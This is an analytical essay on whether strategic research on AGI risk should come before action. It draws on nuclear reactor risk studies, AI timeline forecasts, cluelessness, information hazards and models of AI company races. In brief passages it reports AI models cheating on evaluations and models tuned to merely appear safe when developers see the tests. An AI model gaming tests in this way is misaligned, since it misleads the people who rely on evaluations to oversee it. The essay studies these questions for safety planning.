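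A ranking of accidents by likelihood can still be correct when the estimated total is badly wrong. If every component fails three times as often as the analysts assumed, every accident that needs two failures becomes nine times as likely, so those accidents stay in the same order. But accidents that need three failures become 27 times as likely and may move up the list. A ranking also can't include accidents that nobody has thought of. The regulator's requirement that the sequences be similar was therefore sensible.

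The ranking also gave regulators more to act on than the total did. A regulator who read that small leaks and human error were major sources of risk could study small leaks and retrain operators. The total, 1 in 20,000, could only help a regulator decide whether to worry more, and it wasn't reliable enough even for that.

The ranking's influence before the accident at Three Mile Island is harder to show. Less than seven months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator had made too little use of the ranking. The regulator owned the study, employed people who understood it and had the power to act, so access to a decision-maker was evidently not enough.

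In *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warns that analysts, including himself, often spend too much time on analysis and too little talking to the people who might use it. He recommends starting with a small analysis and involving decision-makers from the beginning. The reactor study took three years and produced a report that even specialists found hard to follow.

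The clearest changes came after the accident. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 Nunzio Palladino, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described it as important to licensing, new rules, reactor designs and priorities for research and inspections. Risk assessment still plays a major role in American nuclear regulation, according to a commission fact sheet.

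Rasmussen's team deserves some of the credit, because it had developed the method that regulators adopted. But regulators would have learned from the accident itself that small leaks and operators' mistakes were dangerous. The idea wasn't entirely new in 1975 either. Wellock notes that General Electric had argued in the 1960s that regulators were overlooking small mishaps that could lead to serious accidents. The study probably brought risk assessment into regulation sooner and in a better form, but nobody can say how many years sooner.

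### Was it only a winner picked in hindsight?

The earlier estimates partly support the commenter's objection. For the Commission's update in the 1960s, one contractor estimated that major accidents would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The Commission's staff considered both useless. General Electric, which had been right about small mishaps, later estimated a chance of less than 1 in 400 trillion that a reactor would fail to shut down after a common disturbance. The staff thought 1 in 1,000 was reasonable.

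A later event can easily make an old estimate look more accurate than it was. Three Mile Island happened after roughly 400 reactor-years, close to the contractor's figure of 500, but the contractor had very little data and was estimating the chance of a much worse accident.

A better defence of Rasmussen's ranking is that Lewis and colleagues singled it out for praise before the accident, when they could not have known that it would soon look prescient. They also criticised the study severely, so their praise is somewhat credible.

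The objection still holds against broader claims about how often strategic studies succeed. Muehlhauser could have chosen an example from any field and any decade, so one famous success is almost no evidence of the success rate. To estimate that rate, someone would have to list the studies before finding out how they turned out. AGI strategists also have no equivalent of the pump and valve records that Rasmussen's team had. Lewis and colleagues advised analysts without such records to map the possible accidents, state the limits of their knowledge, and not force numbers on what they couldn't quantify.

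### The AI projects on Muehlhauser's list

Muehlhauser's post also gives a small sample of projects chosen before anyone knew their effects. One was *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. They divided copying a human brain into three steps (scanning it, turning the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer) and estimated what each would require.

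The brain emulation roadmap has most clearly influenced other researchers. Carlsmith drew on it in 2020 when he estimated how much computing power would match the human brain, and his estimate informed a forecast of AI timelines. No major funder or government seems to have publicly credited the roadmap with a decision to speed up, slow down or regulate brain emulation, and nobody has made the $30 billion push that Muehlhauser imagined in his probability tree. The roadmap may have helped people decide not to pursue brain emulation, which would be a useful result, but such decisions rarely leave a record.

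Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was still forthcoming when Muehlhauser listed it. Its effects were much more visible after it came out in 2014. Elon Musk recommended it publicly that August, and the following January he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. Sam Altman praised the book in early 2015, and he and Musk helped found OpenAI that December.

This is the strongest evidence on the list that strategic research reached people who could act, but it is not proof. Musk was worried about AI before he recommended the book, and he might have made the donation anyway. Altman and Musk also had other reasons to start a laboratory, including concern about Google's lead.

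Even if the book did cause these decisions, they may not all have reduced the risk. The donation paid for safety research that had few other sources of money. OpenAI, however, became a leading competitor in AI development. Bostrom wanted the first successful project to have a long lead, so by his standard founding another strong competitor could have made things worse. OpenAI's supporters can reply that the alternative was a single company with little outside pressure to be careful. An evaluator who only counted changed decisions would count both the donation and the founding of OpenAI as successes for the book.

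### The biological-anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computation needed to train such a system by comparing it with biological processes, or "anchors".

One anchor was a human lifetime. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a person reaches 10⁹ seconds at about age 32, learning to be an adult takes roughly 10²⁴ calculations. At the other extreme, she put all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over evolution at about 10⁴¹ calculations. She weighted these and the other anchors between them, then forecast when someone could afford the computation, given trends in hardware, algorithms and spending.

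In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050, with about a 15% chance by 2036. In August 2022 she moved her median to around 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to about 35%. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, giving more weight to AI that could speed up AI research, and progress had been faster than she expected. This was a large revision for anyone who had used the first date to plan a career.

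The forecast's effect on Open Philanthropy is less clear. The funder had made AI risk a priority in 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, wrote that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Cotra's first estimate for 2036 was slightly above 10%, so it supported a decision the funder had already made. In 2021 Karnofsky used her report to argue publicly that this century could be the most important in history.

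Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published an example of a grant that it made, refused or resized because of the forecast. Rosenberg at least identifies a finding and a change in spending in an account of how a forecasting tournament helped persuade the same funder to pay for better AI tests.

The report could still have been worth commissioning. If Cotra had found that transformative AI was almost impossible before 2100, Open Philanthropy might have moved money to other causes, and in 2020 it couldn't have ruled out that finding. The later revision was less likely to affect its total spending on AI, because a funder that already can't find enough good projects can't easily give more in response to a shorter forecast. It can choose projects that produce results sooner, so an evaluator looking for the forecast's effects should compare the kinds of projects Open Philanthropy funded before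 and after 2022.

### A bet nobody agreed how to settle

Rozendal and colleagues argued in 2019 that strategy research should take priority in work on existential risk, partly because it could uncover more crucial considerations. Their past examples were the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. A commenter called Max doubted that the successes would continue. He thought many crucial considerations remained, but that strategy research had already found almost all the ones it could reliably find.

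He pointed out that the two sides made different predictions, and that the Convergence team could prove him wrong by producing valuable outputs within a few years. David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the article, replied that he hoped to produce them sooner, but that foundational research might need time. They didn't agree on what would count as valuable, who would judge, or what the deadline would be.

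Strategic studies published in the seven years since then offer some support for Max's view. They have mostly refined existing concerns, with better maps of pathways, better forecasting questions and more explicit models of how AI could speed up AI research. These refinements can be useful, but few would change which broad goals are worth pursuing.

Forethought's study of how to prepare for extremely rapid AI progress is a possible exception. It argues that making AI systems safe would not be enough, because people may have to make other irreversible choices before they can hand the problems to a superintelligence. Someone who had planned to work only on AI safety might change her goals after reading it. But Bostrom and others had already raised many of the individual concerns, so Max could reasonably call it a development of old ideas.

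It was also easier to meet his challenge than to refute his prediction, because a study can be valuable without containing a crucial consideration. The best finding from Rasmussen's team was about which failures deserved attention. It didn't give anyone a new goal, since everyone already wanted to prevent meltdowns. *Conditional Trees* has a similar aim. If it leads governments to watch for better warning signs, the Convergence team's general optimism will look justified, even if Max was right about crucial considerations.

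A shortage of new crucial considerations could mean that few are within reach, as Max thought, or that fewer people have been looking. Oxford closed FHI, which had done much of the best-known work on them, in 2024. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many researchers worked on such questions each year and what they found, and no one appears to have published that information.

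## The argument for strategic research before action, premise by premise

Rozendal and colleagues hoped to find more crucial considerations, but most of their argument for giving strategy research priority would survive without any. For a funder deciding whether to study or act, the argument needs five premises:

1. We don't know which actions would help.
2. Research can find out at a reasonable cost.
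3. Someone will act on the findings.
4. There is time to do the research first.
5. The research does less harm than acting without it.

Whether a premise is true can depend on the decision, so the argument may be sound for a new law but not for a laboratory experiment.

### A model of how research fields mature

The argument relies on a model of how the value of research changes as a field develops. Rozendal and colleagues expect the total value produced by one level of research, such as values, strategy or tactics, to follow an S-shaped curve as the field matures, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again.

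Progress is slow at first because researchers who haven't settled the level above waste effort, as when someone designs a plan for a goal she will later abandon. The problems are also vague and tangled, so researchers have to define the terms and separate the questions before they can answer them. Progress speeds up in the middle phase, when answers from the level above have ruled out many irrelevant questions and each good study leads to several others. It slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. An extra hour of research is then worth more one level down, where progress is starting to speed up.

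Their rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In 2019 they thought this level was strategy. They considered the goal roughly settled but believed the field had only a basic understanding of who the relevant actors were, what those actors could do and which plans were good. The rule covers only the next unit of effort, so they would still keep some moral philosophers working and fund some tactics and direct action, partly because trying things out can answer strategic questions.

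The model isn't based on data, and it is hard to use because progress is slow at both ends of the curve. A funder who sees few new results can't tell from that alone whether a field has just begun or is nearly finished. A decade of slow progress would fit both Max's view and the Convergence team's in their 2019 exchange about crucial considerations.

Checking why progress is slow would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI speeding up AI research led to several good questions, but answering them takes data that companies keep private. Rozendal and colleagues count missing information as a constraint of the late phase. For research on this speedup, the next dollar should probably go to getting the data rather than to another theoretical model, which would add little.

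### What we don't know

*Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (MichaelStJules, 2021) quotes a statement of the first premise by Luke Muehlhauser, who was by then at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention, he concluded it was nearly as likely to do net harm as net good, and that he ended up mostly funding things like knowledge and the training of talented people.

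Sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether an intervention does more good than harm, can make information very valuable. The campaign to warn politicians, for example, lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if it goes well and raises it by 3 if it goes badly. At a credence of 0.6 that it will go well, the campaign has an expected value of zero, and learning for certain how politicians would react is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. If the worst result were no effect, she would run the campaign even without this information, so learning it could only save her the cost of a wasted campaign.

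MichaelStJules extends the doubt to technical safety research. He worries about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI with goals unrelated to ours might wipe us out and fill space with objects that can't suffer, while an AI that almost shares our values might create enormous numbers of minds that can suffer. Research that brings an AI's goals close to ours without fully matching them could therefore make the worst outcomes more likely.

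Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied by comparing AI development to throwing a dart at a board. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, some other parts of the board are terrible outcomes, and missing the board scores nothing. He thinks developers will hit the board whatever safety researchers do, because everyone wants an AI to do roughly what they intended, so better aim would mostly move the dart towards the bullseye. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced that better aim keeps helping close to the bullseye, since an AI with values closer to human ones might also take more interest in creating minds.

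Byrnes also objects more generally to the premise. He thinks that much technical safety work does good on some plausible views and no harm on any. His example is working out what happens if a stray cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's computer, or if a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong. He suspects that governance projects, which made up most of what Muehlhauser assessed, more often do good on some views and harm on others. MichaelStJules thinks this is true of nearly all AI safety work. Nobody has counted how many projects are of each kind, and Byrnes disclosed a personal interest in the answer.

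Convergence can reply that a funder with many good options still doesn't know which is best. But if she picks the wrong one, she still does good, just less than she could have, whereas mistaking a harmful action for a good one can leave everyone worse off. The first premise is therefore a much stronger reason to study a treaty or a publicity campaign than to study which of two harmless experiments to fund.

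### What research can find out

The case for the second premise is that research has already changed priorities and important questions are still open. The open questions Rozendal and colleagues list are how existential risk is divided among its causes, when AI might take off, and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. They concede that success is hard to predict.

The most serious objection draws on *Cluelessness*, in which the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways of not knowing what an act will lead to. Suppose you help an old lady across the road. You delay each other by a few seconds, then you both delay the people you meet, and eventually the delays change which children some couples conceive. Those children's actions will matter far more than your help did.

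These remote effects are unlikely to cancel out. If they are independent and each is equally likely to be good or bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number. So you can't know whether helping her will turn out for the best. Greaves thinks this simple kind of cluelessness is harmless, because you have no more reason to expect good remote effects from helping than from walking past. The remote effects therefore balance in expectation, and you can decide based on the effects you foresee.

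In complex cases, we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Slowing down the leading AI company might give safety researchers more time, or it might let a less careful rival catch up. We can't treat these effects as balanced just because we don't know which is larger.

In a 2020 talk about charity, Greaves considered whether more sophisticated analysis would help, and set the idea aside. GiveWell's 2012 model of a charity that distributes mosquito nets counted little except the deaths of young children. By 2020 the model also covered illness, stillbirths, savings on treatment, insecticide resistance and loss of immunity. Greaves called this progress, but thought it extended our knowledge only slightly. The nets would also affect the size of the population for thousands of years. She expected those effects to outweigh everything in the model, and she didn't know whether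 they were good or bad.

A strategist who finds another argument for each side every month could still be making progress, even though she may feel that she isn't. Suppose a plan's value is the sum of many independent considerations of equal size, each equally likely to count for or against it. If she has found 1% of them, she will judge correctly whether the plan is good or bad on balance about 53% of the time, and this rises to about 67% if she has found a quarter.

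The benefit grows faster than these figures suggest, because she is more likely to be right when the plan is very good or very bad. Her expected gain from following her analysis is proportional to the square root of the share of considerations she has found. Finding 1% of them gives her a tenth of the gain from knowing them all, and finding a quarter gives her half.

This calculation depends on the considerations being similar in size. If the hidden ones are much larger, as Greaves believes, even a long list may account for almost none of the variance in the plan's value. A list that accounts for one ten-thousandth of that variance provides only 1% of the possible gain. The strategist must also search for considerations without favouring one side, which is hard for someone whose career depends on the plan.

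Some philosophers think that a person in a complex case should have a range of credences instead of a single one. Under a rule called maximality, she may choose any option unless another is better on every credence in her range. *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* quotes Mogensen's doubt about applying this rule to work on existential risk, which is that we don't have good evidence that efforts such as spreading awareness of AI's dangers achieve their ultimate aim.

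In the two-programme example, A is better when the credence in abrupt progress is above 4/13 (about 0.31). A funder whose credence ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 may choose either programme. Suppose she commissions the team that is right 80% of the time. If it reports gradual progress, her range moves to between 0.06 and 0.2, and she should choose B. If it reports abrupt progress, her range moves to between 0.5 and 0.8, and she should choose A. Either report settles her choice, as it would for any range between 0.1 and 0.64. With a range from 0.05 to 0.95, she could still choose either programme after either report. Research can therefore resolve moderate cluelessness, but extreme cluelessness needs much stronger evidence than strategists usually have.

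The post *Cluelessness*, which shares its title with Greaves's paper, summarises a harsher argument based on unawareness. Many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us, so we can't assign them even a range of credences. The missing row in the funder's table is one example of this problem, which extends to the whole future.

Strategic research on AGI avoids part of the problem because its goal is narrower. A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades doesn't need to estimate the population in the year 5000. Greaves leans towards work such as preventing human extinction, because its long-run effects seem easier to judge than those of mosquito nets. She also concludes that we need much more research. But someone with MichaelStJules's worries about suffering could still doubt that preventing a catastrophe would be good overall.

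Byrnes thinks this kind of doubt can go too far. He imagines two equally skilled teams who receive the rules of a complicated new board game an hour before they play. One team spends the hour studying the rules and planning for different situations, while the other throws the rules away and watches television. The planners have had no feedback, and some of their ideas may be bad, but Byrnes would still bet on them to win.

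He would probably win, but his analogy supports only the claim that some planning is better than none. A funder usually has to decide whether to pay for more planning than people have already done. The board game also has written rules and an agreed way to win, and nobody else plays during the hour of preparation. AGI strategists have to guess many of the rules while others are already acting.

MichaelStJules replied that thinking about sign errors had been useful to him and changed how he acts. It had also left him more clueless about almost every intervention, so he now looks for combinations of projects whose risks offset each other. He may still be making better decisions, as in the earlier examples of widening uncertainty. But if each further study only makes him hedge more, he will eventually gain nothing from more studies.

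People also disagree about how much effort to spend on remote effects. In a discussion of *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, one commenter rejected the view that, because remote effects matter more, studying them is better than refining estimates of immediate benefits. The commenter saw no point in trying to estimate what a donation to a malaria charity will do more than 30 years from now. That seems right for most strategic work on AGI too. Researchers have a reasonable chance of finding out whether a review board would miss some companies, but very little chance of finding out whether it would improve the next thousand years.

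### Whether anyone will act

Rozendal and colleagues accept that information is valuable only if it eventually affects the world. They also acknowledge that strategists may already know enough to act on, but that too few people are willing and able to use this knowledge. In that case, money for research would do more good if spent on persuading influential people, or on giving more influence to people who would decide well. They reply that it is hard to predict who will use a finding.

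American nuclear regulators had a clear finding about small leaks and did little with it before Three Mile Island, so the worry that research will go unused is realistic. In the two-programme example, a study that is right 80% of the time raises the expected reduction in risk from 0.52 points to 0.64 if the funder always follows it, but only to 0.58 if the funder follows it half the time and otherwise pays for A.

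There are two ways to bring it back to 0.64. The researchers could make the study perfect while the funder still ignores half of what they tell her, or the funder could follow the imperfect study every time. The second is likely to take much less effort, since it may only require a few conversations before the study begins about which results would change her mind.

These figures assume that her willingness to follow a report doesn't depend on what it recommends. If she instead follows only reports that support the programme she already prefers, she will follow 44% of them, but the study will be worth nothing because it will never change her choice. Someone who wants to know whether a funder listens to research should therefore look at how she responds to unwelcome results.

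Publishing a study gives it more chances to be used. If 20 organisations could use it and each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 64%. For a similar reason, Rozendal and colleagues encourage researchers to share even provisional ideas, unless the ideas are dangerous.

### How long a decision can wait

While the funder waits for a report, her programmes may lose some of their effect. Let d be the share they lose. Waiting for the team with q = 0.8 is better than funding A immediately only if

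0.64 × (1 − d) > 0.52,

which means that d has to be below 18.75%. If she will follow the report only half the time, she has to replace 0.64 with 0.58, and the limit falls to about 10%.

We can turn these limits into dates by assuming that a programme's effect is proportional to the time left before AGI arrives. With ten years left, waiting one year reduces the effect by a tenth.

| Study | Largest acceptable loss | Time that must be left for a one-year study |
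|---|---|---|
| Always right, always followed | 32% | 3 years 2 months |
| Right 80% of the time, always followed | 18.75% | 5 years 4 months |
| Right 80% of the time, followed half the time | 10% | 9 years 8 months |

Rozendal and colleagues agree that the sooner a dangerous event is likely to happen, the stronger the case for acting on our best current guess. But in 2019 they were reluctant to act as if little time was left, because hurried actions, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often do lasting damage, and many promising strategies take a long time to work.

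Their position is harder to hold in 2026, when serious forecasts range from an explosion of AI progress in 2027 to AGI around 2050. A funder can't deal with this range by averaging the dates. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is two years away and a 70% chance that it is twenty years away. If she spends a year on a study before acting, she loses half the effect in the first case and a twentieth in the second. Her expected loss is 18.5%, even though the average of almost 15 years seems to leave plenty of time. That loss is just within the limit if she is sure to follow the study, but well over it if she might ignore it.

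A shorter study is often better than none. On the same assumptions, a three-month study that is right 80% of the time is worth waiting for if at least 16 months remain. Fast progress is also a reason to study questions whose answers will last, such as how a government makes decisions in an emergency. Measurements of a particular AI model may be out of date by the time the funder reads them.

The funder loses much less by delaying actions that could backfire. The campaign to warn politicians has an expected value of zero at a credence of 0.6, so she loses nothing in expectation by delaying it. A study that is right 80% of the time would raise its expected value to 0.72 points, and she should wait for the study as long as the campaign would still have some effect afterwards. Convergence's argument is therefore strongest for actions that could do serious harm, even if time is short.

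Other people's actions can push her to act before she has finished her research. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of a government about to pass a premature AI policy that would limit everyone's later options. If nobody can persuade the government to wait, it may be better to step in with incomplete information and limit the damage, even though it would have been best if no one had acted early.

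#### Acting while learning

So far the funder has had to choose between acting and waiting, but she can sometimes do both. Suppose five years remain, the study takes one, and each programme does a fifth of its good every year. If she waits for the report, she can expect 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51 points, slightly less than the 0.52 from committing to A. If she pays for A during the study and then follows the report for the remaining four years, she can expect

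0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.62 points.

This only works if she can switch and if a year of A is useful by itself. Half an emergency shutdown plan, for example, may be worth nothing. People who earn their living from A may also resist closing it, so she should agree with them in advance on what would make her stop.

Acting can also provide information. In the decision theory of *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a forward-looking agent may choose something that looks worse today to learn what causes what and make better decisions later. For example, a funder who prefers A might pay for a small trial of B to see how regulators respond. *Unintended Consequences* also describes agents who know they may have overlooked the true explanation. An agent without this awareness values an experiment only for helping her choose among the explanations she already has.

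Rozendal and colleagues accept that it is hard to know how open policymakers are to concerns about existential risk without dealing with them. But they worry that approaching the wrong people, or doing it badly, could make governments take the subject less seriously. They suggest that AI policy work focus for now on the near and medium term, where people can learn with less risk of lasting harm. Rozendal later explained that by "interacting" with the world they had meant trying to change it, and that watching a system from the inside is valuable and doesn't seem very risky.

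#### Buying more time

People could also slow down AI instead of speeding up the research. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

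Fudenberg and Koh modelled two companies that profit by moving ahead but risk a shared disaster when AI gets too far ahead of safety. Both companies race if the risk is low and slow down out of self-interest if it is high enough. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each company expects of the other. If real companies behave like this, research that credibly showed the risk to be high could lead them to slow down, which would give further research some of the time it needs.

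Delaying AI would also carry risks. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that an extra year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence from 50% to about 49%. During that year, humanity would remain exposed to dangers that a safe superintelligence could remove. Asteroids and other natural risks add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so on these figures a delay is worthwhile unless wars, engineered diseases and other human-made dangers add more than about 1 point. Before supporting a pause, a funder would need to estimate both the risk from these dangers during the delay and how much the extra research would reduce the risk from superintelligence.

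### Harm from true information

Rozendal and colleagues think strategic research is less likely to do direct harm than action is. Its recommendations are general and a long way from being carried out, so people have more chances to notice a mistake, and the researchers can change course as they learn. But general advice can also influence more people. A mistaken belief about which AI company ought to lead could misdirect hundreds of them, whereas a badly designed grant wastes one budget.

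Even correct research can create information hazards, which are risks of harm from finding or spreading true information. A strategist who describes how a catastrophe could happen may give a reckless person an idea, and one who publishes a plan may help its opponents block it.

Tests for dangerous abilities are a clear case. To find out whether an AI model can do something harmful, testers often have to coax the ability out of it, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that the same techniques could help a bad actor with a similar model. Developers who can see all the tests may also end up with models that only appear safe, so the paper suggests keeping some tests private.

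Whether to publish depends on what attackers and defenders would have known anyway, as *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) explains. It also depends on how easily each side can use the knowledge. Suppose a public report helps a funder remove 0.12 points of risk but has a 10% chance of giving an attacker an idea that adds 1 point. The net benefit is 0.02 points. If there is an even chance that the attacker would have had the idea anyway, the expected harm halves and the net benefit rises to 0.07. If there is also an even chance that the funder would have learned the same thing elsewhere, the expected benefit halves and the net benefit falls to 0.01.

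The funder could ask for the report to be kept private and get most of the benefit with less of the danger. But then outsiders couldn't check or use it. The confidential forecasts that Rosenberg cites in defence of his field have the same problem.

#### Telling rivals where they stand

Research can also cause harm by showing AI companies how they compare with one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the best-known model of this, a race between developers that Armstrong and colleagues modeled in 2016. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was more dangerous when all the developers knew one another's capabilities than when each knew only its own.

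*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that this holds only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. When public knowledge shows developers that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader feels safe and the others have little hope. But when it shows them that they are close, they may cut corners to get ahead. This second effect is stronger in highly decisive races, so public knowledge raises the danger. As races become less decisive, the first effect becomes the stronger one, and public knowledge lowers the danger.

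More recent models tend to favour openness, with exceptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that companies are less likely to keep to a slow pace if they can hide new capabilities for a while, since a company that cheats can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they assume that a company that stops can't restart, and find that both companies may race until disaster if news of a stop travels very slowly.

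*Racing to Ruin* also covers companies that suspect their rival will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster news about the rival can at first make matters worse because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

These results all come from mathematics and simulation. Nobody has measured how decisive the real race is or how much the companies trust each other, so an organisation such as METR, which publishes measurements of rival companies' models, can't yet calculate whether publishing them makes the race safer. Publishing a wide gap seems less dangerous than publishing a near tie, but if an organisation published only wide gaps, people would soon infer a near tie whenever it published nothing.

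Strategic research may also attract people to what it warns about, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* may have done with some of OpenAI's founders. Rozendal and colleagues add that if researchers exaggerate how little anyone knows, careful people may hold back while careless ones take the lead.

These risks don't make research more dangerous than action in general, since a law or treaty can do all the same harm and is harder to withdraw. But people can't take back a published idea either, so the fifth premise is most defensible for work that researchers can share in stages.

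### Rival approaches

Someone who rejects the argument can still take strategy seriously, for example by learning through direct work. An engineer who builds a containment system produces something useful even if her priorities were slightly wrong, and she discovers problems that nobody would have predicted before starting the work. METR learned a lot about AI misbehaviour because models cheated on tests meant to measure something else.

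Direct work is most attractive when mistakes are small and feedback is quick, but people learn much less from it about rare events. An engineer can find out in a week whether her containment system works on today's models, but she can't learn by building it whether governments would require it in a crisis. She is also likely to keep believing in her project.

Rozendal and colleagues quote Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, as saying that researchers are too uncertain about the core problems to pick out the most important one. He advised people entering the field to get a feel for the research landscape instead.

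One advantage of following his advice is speed. A minister who must make a decision next week can't wait for a one-year study, but she can call someone who already knows the subject. Suppose two years remain in the two-programme example. A one-year study that is right 80% of the time would leave the funder with 0.32 points, below the 0.52 she gets by choosing A at once. An adviser who is right only 65% of the time but answers within a week would leave her with 0.54. Expertise takes years to build, though, so the adviser has to guess in advance which subjects the minister will ask about.

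A third approach is to favour actions that look good under most assumptions. McAleese calls these "robustly positive actions" and includes work on AI safety, governance and the analysis of existential risks. In the two-programme example, programme C is such an action, since it does fairly well however fast AI progresses. Having C available also shortens the time a funder should be willing to wait. The study with q = 0.8 now adds only about 0.09 points to C's 0.57, so waiting for it makes sense only if the delay reduces the programmes' effect by less than about 13%.

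Deciding which assumptions to test is hard. McAleese thinks safety research looks robust, but MichaelStJules fears it could increase suffering. It might also make a dangerous product reliable enough to sell sooner. An action may withstand every objection on the funder's list and still fail because of one she hasn't heard. Finding such objections is part of strategic research.

Spreading money across several projects is a simpler kind of protection. A funder who divides her budget equally between A and B, and gets half the effect of each, removes 0.55 points of risk if progress is abrupt and 0.4 if it is gradual. Her worst result is double the 0.2 points she would get from A alone, but the expected reduction falls from 0.52 points to 0.46. She might reasonably accept that if she has little confidence in her 40% credence, though half of her money would still go to the wrong programme.
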